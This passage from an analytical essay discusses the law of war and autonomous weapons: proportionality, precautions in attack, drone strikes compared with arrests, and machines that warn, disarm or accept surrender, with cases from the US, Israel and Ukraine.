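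The critics have the much stronger argument. The administration's position is also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's version of the law of war, since American forces could evidently stop such boats without much danger to themselves. Secretary of State Marco Rubio conceded that capture was possible when he said after the first strike that the president had chosen to blow up the boat instead of intercepting it. Rubio argued that interceptions had not deterred the cartels, which may be a reason for a new policy but does not show that the boat could not be stopped.

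Boardings also show how often suspicion is wrong. According to Coast Guard figures cited by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the strikes, between a fifth and a quarter of the boats the Coast Guard stopped had no drugs on board. If the same share applied to the boats the military destroyed, six or seven of every 30 were carrying none. The real number could be lower, because the military may choose its targets more carefully and some crews the Coast Guard stopped may have thrown their drugs overboard. Nobody can now check the sunken boats, and an American court would not normally impose the death penalty even for proven smuggling.

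On 2 September two men who had survived a strike on a boat were clinging to the wreckage when American forces struck again and killed them. The White House said the admiral in command had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed. After a strike on a semi-submersible in October, the US Navy picked up two survivors and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. Ecuador released its citizen, saying it had no evidence that he had committed a crime there.

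## Proportionality and the choice of weapon

Police officers and soldiers must both use force proportionately, but they weigh different things. The police weigh the threat a person poses against the harm that force would do to him and anyone near him. Soldiers weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage, and they do not count the death of the fighter they are aiming at.

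### A bomb-maker in a shared house

Suppose a man suspected of making bombs for an insurgent group rents the top room of a house with five other tenants. At three in the morning he is asleep, and a drone with a small missile is overhead. Its operators expect a strike to kill him and two of the other tenants.

Under police rules the strike is plainly unlawful. *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* (Gaggioli, 2013), a report on an ICRC meeting of 22 experts, explains that lethal force is proportionate only against someone who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The man's bombs may kill people next week, but he poses no such threat while he sleeps. The strike would fail this test even if the police could not arrest him, because lethal force requires an imminent threat as well as necessity. The danger to the tenants strengthens the case against the strike. New York City's rules,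 which Andresen cites for comparison in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table*, forbid officers to fire when this would unnecessarily endanger innocent people.

Now suppose the government is at war with the group, and the man is a lawful target because his continuous job is making bombs for its attacks. The planners don't count his death as a harm to be weighed, and consider only whether killing two tenants would be excessive. If nobody else in the province can build a bomb that gets past the army's jammers, and his bombs kill four soldiers a month, many commanders would say the two deaths were not excessive. If he is one of a dozen apprentices, they probably would be. So a strike that failed the test of policing may pass the test of war, although it would kill the same people.

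The experts in Gaggioli's report discussed a similar man, a fighter asleep at home with his family in an area the government controlled. A small majority applied the rules of war. Some of them argued that letting soldiers attack a fighter only while he posed an imminent threat would mean treating him like a civilian. The minority applied police rules, because every fact except his membership of the group supported doing so. He was away from other fighters, he wasn't fighting, and soldiers could probably capture him. In the minority's view, the chance of capture helps to decide which kind of proportionality applies.

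Gaggioli also describes a 2005 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about a raid that turned into a gunfight, in which Turkish security forces killed armed members of the Kurdish group PKK. The court found a violation of the right to life, partly because the forces had no non-lethal weapons and no training in making arrests without killing. Turkey did not accept that it was in an armed conflict, which may have led the court to apply policing rules, so the judgment is a weaker guide to what armies must do in war.

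### Choosing another way to attack

In war, the proportionality test does not compare a strike with an arrest. The comparison with other methods comes from a separate rule, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) of Additional Protocol I of 1977, which requires planners to take every feasible step, when they choose their "means and methods of attack", to prevent civilian harm or at least keep it as low as possible. Two expected civilian deaths may be avoidable even if they are not excessive. If planners could just as well strike the bomb-maker the next morning on an empty road, they are not allowed to hit the house, however important he is.

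Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this rule can govern the timing and direction of an attack as well as the accuracy of bombing. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf war, pilots were told to attack bridges in towns lengthwise, so that a bomb dropped too early or too late would probably land in the river and not on houses.

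Quéguiner reports that most legal writers leave the choice of weapon to the commander. He partly disagrees, concluding that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons but must use any they already have when practically possible. By the same reasoning, an army need not buy drones with loudspeakers, but its planners should consider sending a patrol that is already nearby.

The rule probably covers arrests, though a planner might object that it applies only to means of *attack*, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence, and that an arrest is not one. Soldiers who raid a house are ready to shoot, so a raid is a way of attacking even if it ends in an arrest. Article 57(1) also requires constant care for civilians in all "military operations", and Quéguiner reads this as a separate duty that covers more than attacks. But the text does not mention arrests, so a government could argue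 that they don't belong in the comparison.

A more serious limit is that Article 57 protects the tenants but not the bomb-maker. A marksman who shot him on the doorstep would comply with it just as a patrol that arrested him would. If he lived alone, the rule would give planners no reason to prefer an arrest, and critics would have to rely on the disputed duty to capture.

Article 57 also requires attackers to give civilians an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Andresen writes that attackers will always ignore this duty in drone strikes, which depend on surprise. A patrol can surround the house and then order everyone out. If a drone's operators gave the same order, the bomb-maker could walk out among the tenants, and the operators would have to strike the whole group or let him go. A force that cannot detain anyone therefore has more to lose by giving a warning.

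### When is a patrol feasible?

The states that negotiated the Protocol could not agree on what "feasible" means and left it undefined, as the ICRC (2021) notes on its blog. Some cases are easy. A raid is feasible if the house is in a district the army controls and a patrol is ten minutes away, but not if the house is 40 kilometres behind enemy lines.

The difficult cases are raids that are possible but dangerous. A planner can reasonably count the danger to his soldiers as a reason against a raid. But a small danger cannot make a raid unfeasible, since almost every raid carries some.

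Suppose the raid would save both tenants but carried a one in 20 chance of losing a soldier. A planner who refused it for that reason alone would be valuing one soldier's life at 40 civilians' lives or more. The law sets no ratio, but that refusal would be hard to describe as taking all feasible precautions. If the chance of losing a soldier were one in two, the implied ratio would be at least four to one, and many commanders would defend refusing the raid.

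The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This is sensible, because a drone above the house normally has no information about the patrol and could not send it anyway. It also partly corrects the incentive to use weapons with few options, because the duty takes into account everything the planner could use that night, not just what the drone can do. The correction does not extend to what armies buy, so an army that has replaced most of its infantry with drones will often be able to say truthfully that it had no patrol to send.

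Geoffrey Corn, a military lawyer cited in *Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities*, thinks precautions often suit soldiers' instincts better than the "more amorphous" rule of proportionality. In the bomb-maker's case, for example, officers can estimate how many people a raid and a strike would each kill, but nobody can calculate how many tenants' lives his death is worth.

### Compared with a bomb, or with an arrest

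A drone strike looks restrained compared with a heavier bombing, but harsh compared with an arrest. President Obama made the first comparison in 2013, when he defended drone strikes by saying that conventional air power and missiles were far less precise and likely to kill more civilians. According to Andresen, the Hellfire missile that drones typically fire has a 20-pound warhead and a blast radius of 50 feet, while a Tomahawk cruise missile has a 1,000-pound warhead and a blast radius of several hundred feet. In July 2002 an Israeli F-16 dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza City home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas leader, killing him, his aide and 15 civilians, most of them children.

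Andresen thinks Obama's comparison is false. Defenders of drones assume that without them a government would use another weapon against the same target, an assumption he calls the *interchangeability thesis*. But firing cruise missiles into populated areas would nearly always be unlawful or politically unacceptable, so the usual alternative to a drone strike was no air strike. American intelligence officials counted more than 450 strikes outside areas of active hostilities after Obama took office. Andresen finds it unimaginable that the government could have secretly carried out that many cruise-missile attacks or commando raids.

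If he is right, a government that approves two bombings a year without drones might approve 40 strikes a year with them, to use invented numbers. If each bombing kills ten civilians and each strike kills one, the yearly total doubles from 20 to 40, even though each strike kills fewer civilians. Similarly, when Chicago's patrol officers first received Tasers, they mostly used them in addition to other kinds of force.

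Andresen's statistical evidence is weaker than this argument. He compares American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2011 with NATO's bombing during the Kosovo war of 1999, which crewed aircraft carried out from above 15,000 feet. Estimates for Kosovo range from one civilian killed for every two combatants to one for every 25, and those for Pakistan from one in four to one in 25. He concludes that drones have not been shown to spare more civilians. But the estimates for Kosovo run from 20 to 1,200 dead civilians and from 1,000 to 18,000 dead combatants, so almost any campaign would fall within the range. NATO was also bombing a regular army, while the drone strikes targeted individuals who lived among civilians, and nobody knows how many people crewed aircraft would have killed in the same villages.

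The argument about additional strikes does not depend on those figures, but it leaves out what happens when nobody strikes. A bomb-maker who is left alone goes on making bombs, and the comparison should also include the people those bombs kill.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A planner choosing how to deal with the man in the shared house should compare the strike with a raid, with waiting and with leaving him alone, not with a one-ton bomb that nobody would have dropped. A government deciding whether to send drones to a new country should also count the strikes it would not make without them. Obama's comparison is fair only where heavier weapons are the real alternative. They often are on the front line in Ukraine, where an army without a drone would probably fire a mortar or a howitzer at the same trench.

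Andresen also proposes changing the law. Outside areas of fighting, attackers would have to classify the whole area a strike would destroy, so a block of flats would remain a protected civilian object even with a militant inside. The shared house would then be off limits to missiles. He admits that states increasingly act otherwise.

### Had capture become theoretical?

In May 2012 The New York Times reported that Obama approved the names of terrorism suspects to "kill or capture", but that capture had "become largely theoretical". If so, the American government had in practice stopped comparing drone strikes with arrests.

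Senator Saxby Chambliss, the senior Republican on the intelligence committee, told the newspaper that the policy was to kill important targets instead of capturing them, according to a passage reproduced by Common Dreams. He was a political opponent, but his post gave him access to secret briefings. The number of strikes is better evidence than his statement, because only a handful of American captures outside Afghanistan and Iraq became public in those years.

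The United States still had the option of capturing suspects. In 2011 American forces seized Ahmed Warsame, a Somali militant, from a boat in the Gulf of Aden. In October 2013 commandos took Abu Anas al-Libi, an al-Qaeda suspect, off a street in Tripoli. The same weekend, a Navy SEAL team tried to seize a militant leader in the Somali town of Barawe but met heavy fire and left without him. In Afghanistan, where the United States had troops and prisons, its forces held thousands of detainees.

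In May 2013 the administration also announced conditions for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. Officials had to judge that capture was not feasible and be nearly certain that no non-combatant would be hurt. The second condition would have ruled out the strike on the shared house, even if the law of war allowed it. But the conditions were policy, not law, and they did not apply in Afghanistan, Iraq or Syria. The first condition also concerned feasibility "at the time of the operation", so planners who had never moved a team within reach could truthfully say that capture was not feasible.

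The newspaper's phrase seems to describe fairly what happened outside the war zones, but it does not show that drones replaced capture. Many of the targets lived where no arrest team could easily go, and the administration had few places to hold new prisoners. The magazine Providence (2016) argued that Obama used drones in Libya, Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan in ways he arguably would not have used crewed aircraft. This supports Andresen's view that drones were mainly used where the alternative was to do nothing.

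### Doing the weighing before launch

People ordered all of those strikes and could weigh each one. With an autonomous weapon, either the software has to weigh the strike or a commander has to do so in advance.

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) explains why proportionality is difficult for a machine to judge. Software might estimate how many civilians a blast will kill, provided it can identify them. Estimating the military advantage is harder because it changes with the situation. A bomb-maker matters less if the army captured his stock of detonators yesterday, and killing him may do harm if his group is about to sign a ceasefire. The machine must then weigh the civilian deaths against the military advantage, and the usual standard is what a reasonable military commander would do. Human Rights Watch regards that as partly a moral judgment and doubts that a machine could make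 it.

Some of this is now out of date. Current AI models could probably read an intelligence file and sensibly explain how much a bomb-maker matters, but a cheap drone with no radio link would not have the file or the news about the ceasefire. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) uses formulae to show how certainty, harm and advantage affect one another. The formulae could help an engineer structure a program, but somebody would still have to decide how much civilian harm a given advantage can justify.

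The usual reply is that the commander can make this decision before launch if the place, the time and the targets are narrow enough. Suppose a weapon may attack only military trucks on one desert road for two hours, and one truck in 100 has a civilian close enough to be killed. If the weapon attacks ten trucks, the commander can weigh about a 10 per cent chance of endangering at least one civilian against the value of stopping them. If it searches a province for a month and attacks 100 trucks, the chance rises to 63 per cent, and the commander can no longer know what each truck will be worth when the weapon reaches it. Deciding before launch works poorly for the shared house even with a short time limit, because tenants come and go.

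Human Rights Watch answers that proportionality depends on conditions at the moment of attack, and that a commander at launch relies on the manufacturer's predictions. It also warns that armies rarely confine weapons to the settings used to justify them. Defenders of cluster munitions used to point to isolated targets in deserts, but armies used the munitions in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This history is a good reason to distrust promises about future use, but it does not show that the attack on the desert road would be unlawful.

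The duty to call off an attack poses a greater difficulty. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Quéguiner infers that orders given in advance can never be final. In April 1999 NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy they were bombing in Yugoslavia was military. They paused the bombing for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attack after receiving a report of civilian vehicles. In another case, a pilot who had already released a guided bomb saw a church near his target and steered the bomb into a wood.

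Once an autonomous weapon has lost its radio link, nobody can judge proportionality for it. Its designers could still make it abandon an attack whenever it detects anyone nearby who does not fit the target profile. The software would then have to detect bystanders, but not judge how many deaths the target would justify. This rule would be stricter than the law, and an enemy could exploit it by keeping civilians close to his trucks. It would also fail whenever bystanders were out of sight, such as the tenants asleep under the bomb-maker's room.

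## Machines that warn, disarm or take prisoners

The argument's first premise, that autonomous weapons can only watch, ignore or kill the people they find, is true of most armed drones in mass production but not of every armed machine. For about twenty years companies have offered robots that can shout warnings or fire pepper spray, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots in Ukraine. If the only problem is that most weapons lack these options, armies could buy machines that have them.

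### Warnings at a fence

South Korea has the best-known examples. In 2006 Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea. According to its publicity, the gun could demand a password from a stranger, recognise raised arms as a surrender, and sound an alarm or fire rubber bullets before anyone resorted to its machine gun. A spokesman told Stars and Stripes in 2010 that it could detect people automatically but could not fire at them automatically. Simon Parkin, who visited the rival firm DoDAAM for the BBC in 2015, described a turret that plays a recorded order to turn back or face gunfire. DoDAAM's engineers told him the original design could fire by itself, but customers had asked for safeguards. An operator now types a password to unlock the gun and then gives the command to shoot.

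These accounts come from companies that sell guns, and their claims about warnings are more convincing than their claims about recognizing surrender. If the accounts are right, the machine gives the warning and a person decides whether to shoot.

A warning works unusually well at a closed border. In the earlier worked example, shouting a warning helped a weapon that could not search anyone only if some of the people who heard it surrendered or went home. At a fence across an empty zone, the defender only wants people to go home, and nobody has to come out to collect those who do. A farmer who needs to use a road past a military position can't turn back so easily.

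People may also be using the land beside a fence. Israel guards its Gaza border with Sentry Tech, a line of remotely operated gun turrets whose cameras record constantly. Brehm cites a 2010 news report of a shooting after which it was unclear whether the casualties were farmers or gunmen.

Brehm also collects manufacturers' claims about patrol robots. In a US Air Force demonstration in 2004, the SCOUT robot confronted an intruder at an airfield. A human controller gave the man orders, and when he refused to obey, the robot disabled him with pepper spray. Manufacturers advertise this kind of robot as capable of "on-the-spot detainment". A trade magazine credited the Guardium, an Israeli patrol vehicle, with having detained one person who crossed a fence, though its makers describe it as holding suspicious people back until soldiers arrive.

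Pepper spray would appeal to designers because Petersen and colleagues found that chemical sprays seriously hurt far fewer people than Tasers, batons or dogs. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets police use tear gas and pepper spray, forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. A robot armed with pepper spray may therefore be lawful at an airfield gate but unlawful at the front, where a machine gun in its place would be legal.

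### A turret in Hebron and a bomb robot in Dallas

In September 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had put a remotely controlled turret above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The turret can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it was testing ways to disperse crowds and would not fire live ammunition from the turret. Two months later the Associated Press described similar turrets over the al-Aroub refugee camp, where witnesses had seen them fire tear gas at protesters. The maker, Smart Shooter, supplies software that keeps the gun on a moving target, but a soldier decides whether to fire. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, objected to Israeli companies using residents for training.

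The Hebron turret has almost the opposite limits to an armed drone. Its operator can hurt a person in several ways but can't shoot to kill, although sponge-tipped bullets sometimes kill anyway. The operator can't question or arrest anyone either, but soldiers at the checkpoint below can. The objection to the turret is therefore more that soldiers may fire it where they would otherwise have done nothing, as Chicago's patrol officers at first did with their Tasers, than that it forces them to kill.

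In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot to kill Micah Johnson, a gunman and army veteran who had taken cover in a college building. Officers attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him and detonated the charge. The police chief, David Brown, told reporters that they "saw no other option" that would not have put officers in grave danger. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved.

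The officers chose to use an explosive after negotiation had failed. The robot did not act autonomously, and its lack of options did not cause their decision. Bomb squads use these robots in many ways, including to carry telephones to people who have barricaded themselves in. The dispute is therefore about whether the officers could have waited longer.

Two months later, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to disarm a man wanted for attempted murder. The Los Angeles Times reported that he was lying behind a makeshift barricade in the desert with a rifle near his feet. While deputies distracted him with a helicopter and loudspeakers, an operator drove the robot up to him in the dark and took the rifle away with its arm. He then surrendered. Disarming him this way took a team of officers. Johnson had been shooting at police and would have been much harder to approach, so this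 does not prove that Dallas could have ended the same way.

### Surrendering to a ground robot

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its robots. According to the brigade's statement, quoted in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026), aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives had attacked Russian fortifications, and another robot was approaching a wrecked dugout when the men inside gave up to avoid being blown up. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* adds that the two survivors wrote their surrender on a piece of cardboard, which the Ukrainians saw through a drone's camera. Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* reports that a drone then led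 them down the road to waiting Ukrainian infantry, so the brigade's claim to have used no infantry is true only of the assault.

In the Philadelphia Inquirer's (2025) more dramatic account, the robot fired a rocket and broadcast an order to surrender or die, and seventeen Russians came out. The Kyiv Independent (2025) reported at the time of the announcement that, according to the brigade, the Russians surrendered as another robot approached. The smaller number is more likely, because the most detailed accounts of the surrender give it.

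The robot threatened the two men, but people read the cardboard sign, held back the explosive and took the prisoners. A robot with software that could only find dugouts and drive into them would have killed both men.

Several later cases follow the same pattern:

- In the winter of 2026, a robot platoon commander told 24 Канал, Russian soldiers killed a member of a Ukrainian reconnaissance group that was searching a settlement. The group pulled back, and drones and a ground robot with a heavy machine gun fired on the Russians for five to seven minutes. Ukrainian scouts were still close enough to talk to them, and four or five Russians shouted that they wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians took them prisoner.
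- In late January 2026 an armed ground robot forced three Russians to surrender near Lyman, according to its manufacturer, DevDroid. UNITED24 Media, which relays the claim, says that in several such cases operators kept surrendering soldiers in view until ground forces could take custody of them.
- In July 2026, 24 Канал reported, a Ukrainian regiment used a drone with a loudspeaker to order three Russians near Pokrovsk to lay down their arms. They followed it to Ukrainian positions.

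The largest claimed capture is the weakest evidence of what robots can do. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that Ukraine took more than 250 prisoners in the Donbas with the help of explosive-filled armoured carriers and robots dropped behind Russian lines. But a Ukrainian staff officer told NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) that the Russians had been cut off without adequate supplies, and encircled soldiers were surrendering for lack of supplies long before robots existed. Walsroder Zeitung's *„Trojanische“ Panzer und Kampfroboter zwingen russische Soldaten zur Kapitulation* (2026) describes the ground robots as remotely controlled.

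None of these reports describes software recognising or accepting a surrender. John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told reporters in February 2026 that ground robots need an operator's constant attention because they cannot yet navigate reliably on their own. Noone likewise expects full autonomy on the ground to take some time, since even drones with the latest vision systems struggle over churned-up terrain. Nearly all the evidence also comes from the Ukrainian military or a manufacturer, which both have reasons to publicise successes but no reason to report that a robot drove past someone trying to surrender.

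These cases are evidence against the first premise as a claim about hardware, but much weaker evidence against it as a claim about autonomous weapons, because in each case a human operator or nearby soldiers supplied the option that the machine lacked. Ukrainian officers hope to need fewer operators. One of them, Captain Max Maslii, told Defense One that people would eventually place the drones, maintain the systems that manage them and turn them on. Someone would still have to watch for soldiers holding up cardboard signs to surrender.

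### Attacking the rifle

John Canning, an engineer who worked on weapons for the US Navy, proposed in 2006 that armed robots should attack weapons and leave attacks on people to humans. In his most ambitious version, a robot walks up to an enemy soldier, takes his rifle, cuts it in half with a diamond-tipped saw and gives him back the halves. Wood quotes this with approval and writes that in a conventional war, robots could break the enemy's weapons and leave the soldiers unharmed.

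Disarming fighters instead of killing them would avoid most of the difficulties about surrender, because a robot that saws up the rifle of a man who was about to give up has not wronged him. Mistaking a farmer for a fighter would also do less harm, since the farmer would lose a hoe rather than his life.

Sparrow doubts that disarming enemies without harming them is practical. Anything powerful enough to disable a weapon from a distance usually endangers the people beside it. A shot at an artillery piece or a tank's cannon may kill the crew, and a shot at a ship's guns may pierce the hull. He accepts that Canning imagined tools that would disarm soldiers without hurting them, such as a saw, but thinks this scenario unlikely because a robot close enough to reach a soldier's rifle would be exposed to his grenades and his comrades' rifles.

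Another version of the proposal would let robots attack only other machines. Sparrow objects that this would remove most of the military reason for having the robots. It would also require software to tell a robotic tank from one with people inside, and the two may look the same.

The effect of disarming a soldier may not last. He has neither surrendered nor fallen into anyone's power, so the law, as usually read, allows another drone to attack him a minute later. He may also find another rifle. Canning's robot is most useful when someone is close enough to arrest the disarmed man, as the deputies in Los Angeles County were.

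Designers could instead give machines less-lethal weapons, which Sparrow prefers to call "sub-lethal" because nearly all of them sometimes kill. Rubber bullets can hit the temple, gas can suffocate people with asthma, and a microwave weapon meant to drive people away can burn someone who cannot leave. He concludes that soldiers who have surrendered and are obeying reasonable orders have a right not to be attacked with these weapons either.

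### A rule against needless killing by design

Wood's argument against robots designed to kill goes further than Canning's proposal. It rests on the ban on unnecessary suffering in Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I, which Goodman also uses to argue for a duty to capture. The idea goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up small exploding bullets. They reasoned that an army needs only to disable enemy soldiers, and that a weapon that makes their death inevitable goes beyond this need.

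Wood applies the ban more narrowly than Goodman does, to the people who design weapons. He accepts that a soldier may aim at an enemy's chest, since the ban does not govern where soldiers aim. But a robot is a weapon, and its aiming program is part of its design. If engineers program it to hit the chest when hitting the legs would win the battle just as well, they have built a weapon that kills needlessly.

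A program that always aims at vital organs could make a lawful bullet much deadlier, though a critic can reply that the bullet is the same whoever fires it and that states have never treated ordinary rifle bullets as causing unnecessary suffering. Wood cites a 1997 ICRC proposal to treat a weapon as excessive if it killed more than 25 per cent of the people it hit before they reached hospital, or more than 5 per cent of those who reached it. A robot with perfect aim might well exceed both figures. The ICRC dropped the proposal after governments objected, so these thresholds are not law.

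It is harder to say whether a robot that aims to wound would fight as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 soldiers hit in the chest, 60 die and 95 stop fighting at once, while of every 100 hit in the legs, 15 die and 70 stop fighting at once. Aiming at the legs saves 45 lives but leaves 25 more soldiers able to shoot back. Those 25 can damage only the robot if nothing else is within range, but they may kill infantry advancing behind it.

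Wood concedes that his argument fails if lethal robots fight significantly better, but he thinks states must prove that they do before deploying them. He infers this from Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would break the law. He also thinks states must show that the robot has to make the decision to kill without a human. This second demand is his better reply, since an operator with a working radio link can often answer in time. If nobody answers, the robot can still use force that is not expected to kill.

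But Wood also lets people give "blanket permissions" in advance for whatever force the robot considers appropriate, which weakens his rule that it must ask a human before killing. He does this to answer the objection that air combat is too fast for a person to approve each shot. Such permission may be reasonable for a missile already on its way, but an officer who gives it for twelve hours over a whole district has done much the same as anyone who launches an autonomous weapon.

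One of Wood's practical arguments is also out of date. He suggested that small drones with light guns could be cheaper than drones that fire Hellfire missiles, which cost about $117,000 each. Armies now buy small exploding drones for a few hundred dollars, but these cannot aim at a knee. A state that followed his rule would have to pay more for each machine than its enemy did.

### The man with the shattered knee

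Wounding is tempting for designers because it is the only intermediate response a gun can deliver with no one else nearby, but it is also the response that most requires someone to come afterwards.

Wood writes that a bullet through the knee will keep an insurgent on the ground until police or soldiers arrest him, without too great a risk of death if he gets medical attention fairly soon. He adds that an insurgent who escapes will probably be unable to fight, partly because he will have little access to proper medical care. Without that care, he may also die from the wound.

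Many of the wounded would be in his position on a front that drones have made too dangerous for stretcher-bearers. If lack of care raised the deaths among those hit in the legs from 15 in 100 to 40, aiming at the legs would save 20 lives instead of 45. Some of those who died would first spend hours in pain, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against unnecessary suffering. Wood replies that deaths from untreated wounds are no reason to design robots to kill. This is true, but the Geneva Conventions also require the parties to take all possible measures to search for and collect the wounded, so an army that planned to disable hundreds of people by machine would have to plan how to reach them.

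It could send other machines. Noone reports that Russia and Ukraine regularly use ground robots to supply isolated positions and evacuate the wounded, and that most of these robots look like flatbed trolleys on tracks. One could carry an injured enemy if he could climb on or someone was there to lift him, but he would still need a surgeon when he arrived.

### Capture at machine speed

Sean Welsh defends robots that can "deter, capture, wound, or kill" in his 2018 Quillette essay *In Defence of Combat Robots*. He thinks campaigners against killer robots misunderstand what democratic armies are for. Those armies exist to provide defence and security, which they can often do without killing anyone. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore prevent armies from developing machines that would take prisoners.

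That is a good objection to a ban on every armed machine that acts by itself, but it does not apply to a ban only on machines designed to kill people, which is close to what Wood wants.

Welsh's examples also show how easily a designer writing rules can leave out capture. To explain how a robot could use proportionate force, he proposes a table that matches weapons to targets, with an anti-tank missile for a tank and a bullet for an infantryman. The table has no entry for telling the infantryman to put down his rifle. It also doesn't apply the legal test of proportionality, which is whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

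His main argument against requiring a human to approve each attack is that war is becoming too fast for human brains. But the person facing the robot needs several seconds to hear an order, understand it and raise his hands, however fast the robot is. If a fight is too fast for an operator to press a button, it is probably too fast for anyone to surrender. The speed argument is strong for shooting down missiles but weak for most encounters with people on foot, where the robot can usually wait.

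Welsh is more persuasive about aircraft. In 2014 a missile crew in eastern Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, killing all 298 people on board. Welsh argues that a modern autonomous system could have identified the plane as an airliner in 50 milliseconds by querying its transponder. Such a query is an intermediate response because it challenges the aircraft without frightening or hurting anybody. This method would not work for farmers, who don't carry transponders, and the earlier difficulties with surrender beacons suggest that they never will.

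### What it takes to detain someone

Brehm wants human control even over a sentry robot that has only pepper spray, because it can restrict a person's freedom before it hurts anyone. Stopping a person to check who he is restricts his freedom of movement, and holding him even briefly can count as depriving him of liberty. The European Court of Human Rights treats the difference between the two as a matter of degree. A state that detains someone takes on much more extensive duties towards him, and if it holds him as a security threat, it must show that he personally is one.

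One of the judgments she cites shows why this control matters. Border officials at an airport in Azerbaijan held a passenger because of a database error. An official corrected the error in good time, and the court did not regard the delay as a deprivation of liberty. A robot relying on the same database could have kept holding him.

Her requirement seems too strict for the mildest steps. A barrier across a road stops every driver, and nobody expects an official to consider each driver first. An automatic warning at a fence is similar. The case for human control is much stronger once a machine can hurt people or keep them from leaving.

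The law of war leaves slightly more room for autonomous detention. In a war between states, an army may intern enemy soldiers because of their status, without showing that each of them is dangerous. Brehm therefore accepts that an autonomous machine might in theory intercept and detain them, though she thinks procedural safeguards leave very little scope for it. The authorities may intern civilians only exceptionally, for imperative reasons of security, and must decide each case individually.

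Suppose a ground robot with a camera, a loudspeaker and a machine gun finds three soldiers, who raise their hands. Its operator can order them to drop their rifles, open their jackets and turn round. This partial search may miss a grenade in a trouser pocket. A drone can drop a bandage if one of them is bleeding. If the nearest infantry are three kilometres away, the walk takes about 45 minutes. Many small quadcopters can't fly that long on one battery, so at least two of them are needed to escort the soldiers.

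Guarding the three is harder, because a machine gun can keep people in one place only by threatening to kill them. If one of them walks off, two soldiers could take him by the arms, but the operator has to let him go or shoot him, which is the choice that detention was supposed to avoid. The Third Geneva Convention treats the use of weapons against escaping prisoners as an extreme measure and requires a warning first. A man who walks away may also have misunderstood the order or be looking for water.

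Wood imagines robots that drag insurgents to the nearest police station so that a court can try them, which he thinks is probably decades away. Much of what would make this an arrest rather than a kidnapping happens inside the station, where someone has to record who the captive is, treat his injuries, hear his explanation and have the authority to release him. The Geneva Conventions similarly require a tribunal when there is doubt about whether a captured fighter is entitled to prisoner-of-war status, and give interned civilians a right to have their detention reviewed.

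Software could help with some of this by translating for the farmer on the road, comparing his answers with a list of names and calling a lawyer. But a person has to be able to decide that the list is wrong and send him home. An army can add a loudspeaker to a drone in an afternoon, but detention requires guards, medics and officials nearby. An army that has turned to robots because it is short of soldiers may not have them.

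## Human judgement, and the rules proposed to keep it

Most armed drones cannot take a person to someone who could hear his story and let him go, so any human judgement about him has to come before the strike. The fifth premise is that a decision made before launch does not make up for the missing options, but how far that is true depends on exactly what the human decides.

### Three decisions

Someone chooses the weapon, and someone, often the same officer, sets its target profile and the area and hours in which it may operate. With a remotely operated weapon, someone also decides what to do about each person it finds.

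Commanders choose a weapon while other options are still open, and in *McCann* the court also judged that stage of the operation. An officer who hears of the man at dusk can still send a patrol instead of a drone. But if the army has no patrols left, he can only decide whether to act.

An officer who sets limits is deciding about kinds of people. If the officer's description of a target is badly drawn, a patrol using it stops and searches a farmer, while a drone using it kills him. A patrol that stops ten farmers in one morning also reports that the description is wrong, and the officer changes it. A drone with no radio link cannot send back that information. The user of a weapon that cannot search or detain people therefore has to set much tighter limits, and has less chance of finding out that they were wrong.

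An operator who looks at each person can do better than a target profile, but she can choose only among the options her weapon gives her. In the earlier worked example, killing a civilian counted as a loss of 100, letting a fighter go as 10 and detaining anybody as 3. Suppose 100 people match a target profile and 80 of them are fighters. A commander has to decide in advance for the whole group. If the weapon attacks everyone, he loses 2,000 for the 20 civilians killed. If he leaves it on the ground, he loses 800 for the 80 fighters let go, so he should not use it.

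Suppose an operator's camera lets her divide the 100 into two equal groups, one with 48 fighters and the other with 32. She should strike everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, for a total loss of 520. Her judgement reduces the loss by 280, although two civilians die who would have lived if the drone had stayed on the ground. If a patrol detained all 100 instead, the loss would be 300. On these numbers, adding the option to detain reduces the loss more than adding human judgement does, because the operator can still only choose between two poor responses, killing and ignoring. Human judgement reduces it more if the loss from detaining each person exceeds 5.2, which it might where captors are often killed.

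The operator can also do things her drone can't, such as call a patrol or ask for a second drone with a loudspeaker. Ukrainian operators have used ordinary quadcopters to lead surrendering soldiers to Ukrainian lines. The operator is valuable partly because she connects the drone to a force with more options, but this only helps if others are near enough to assist.

### A hearing before the strike

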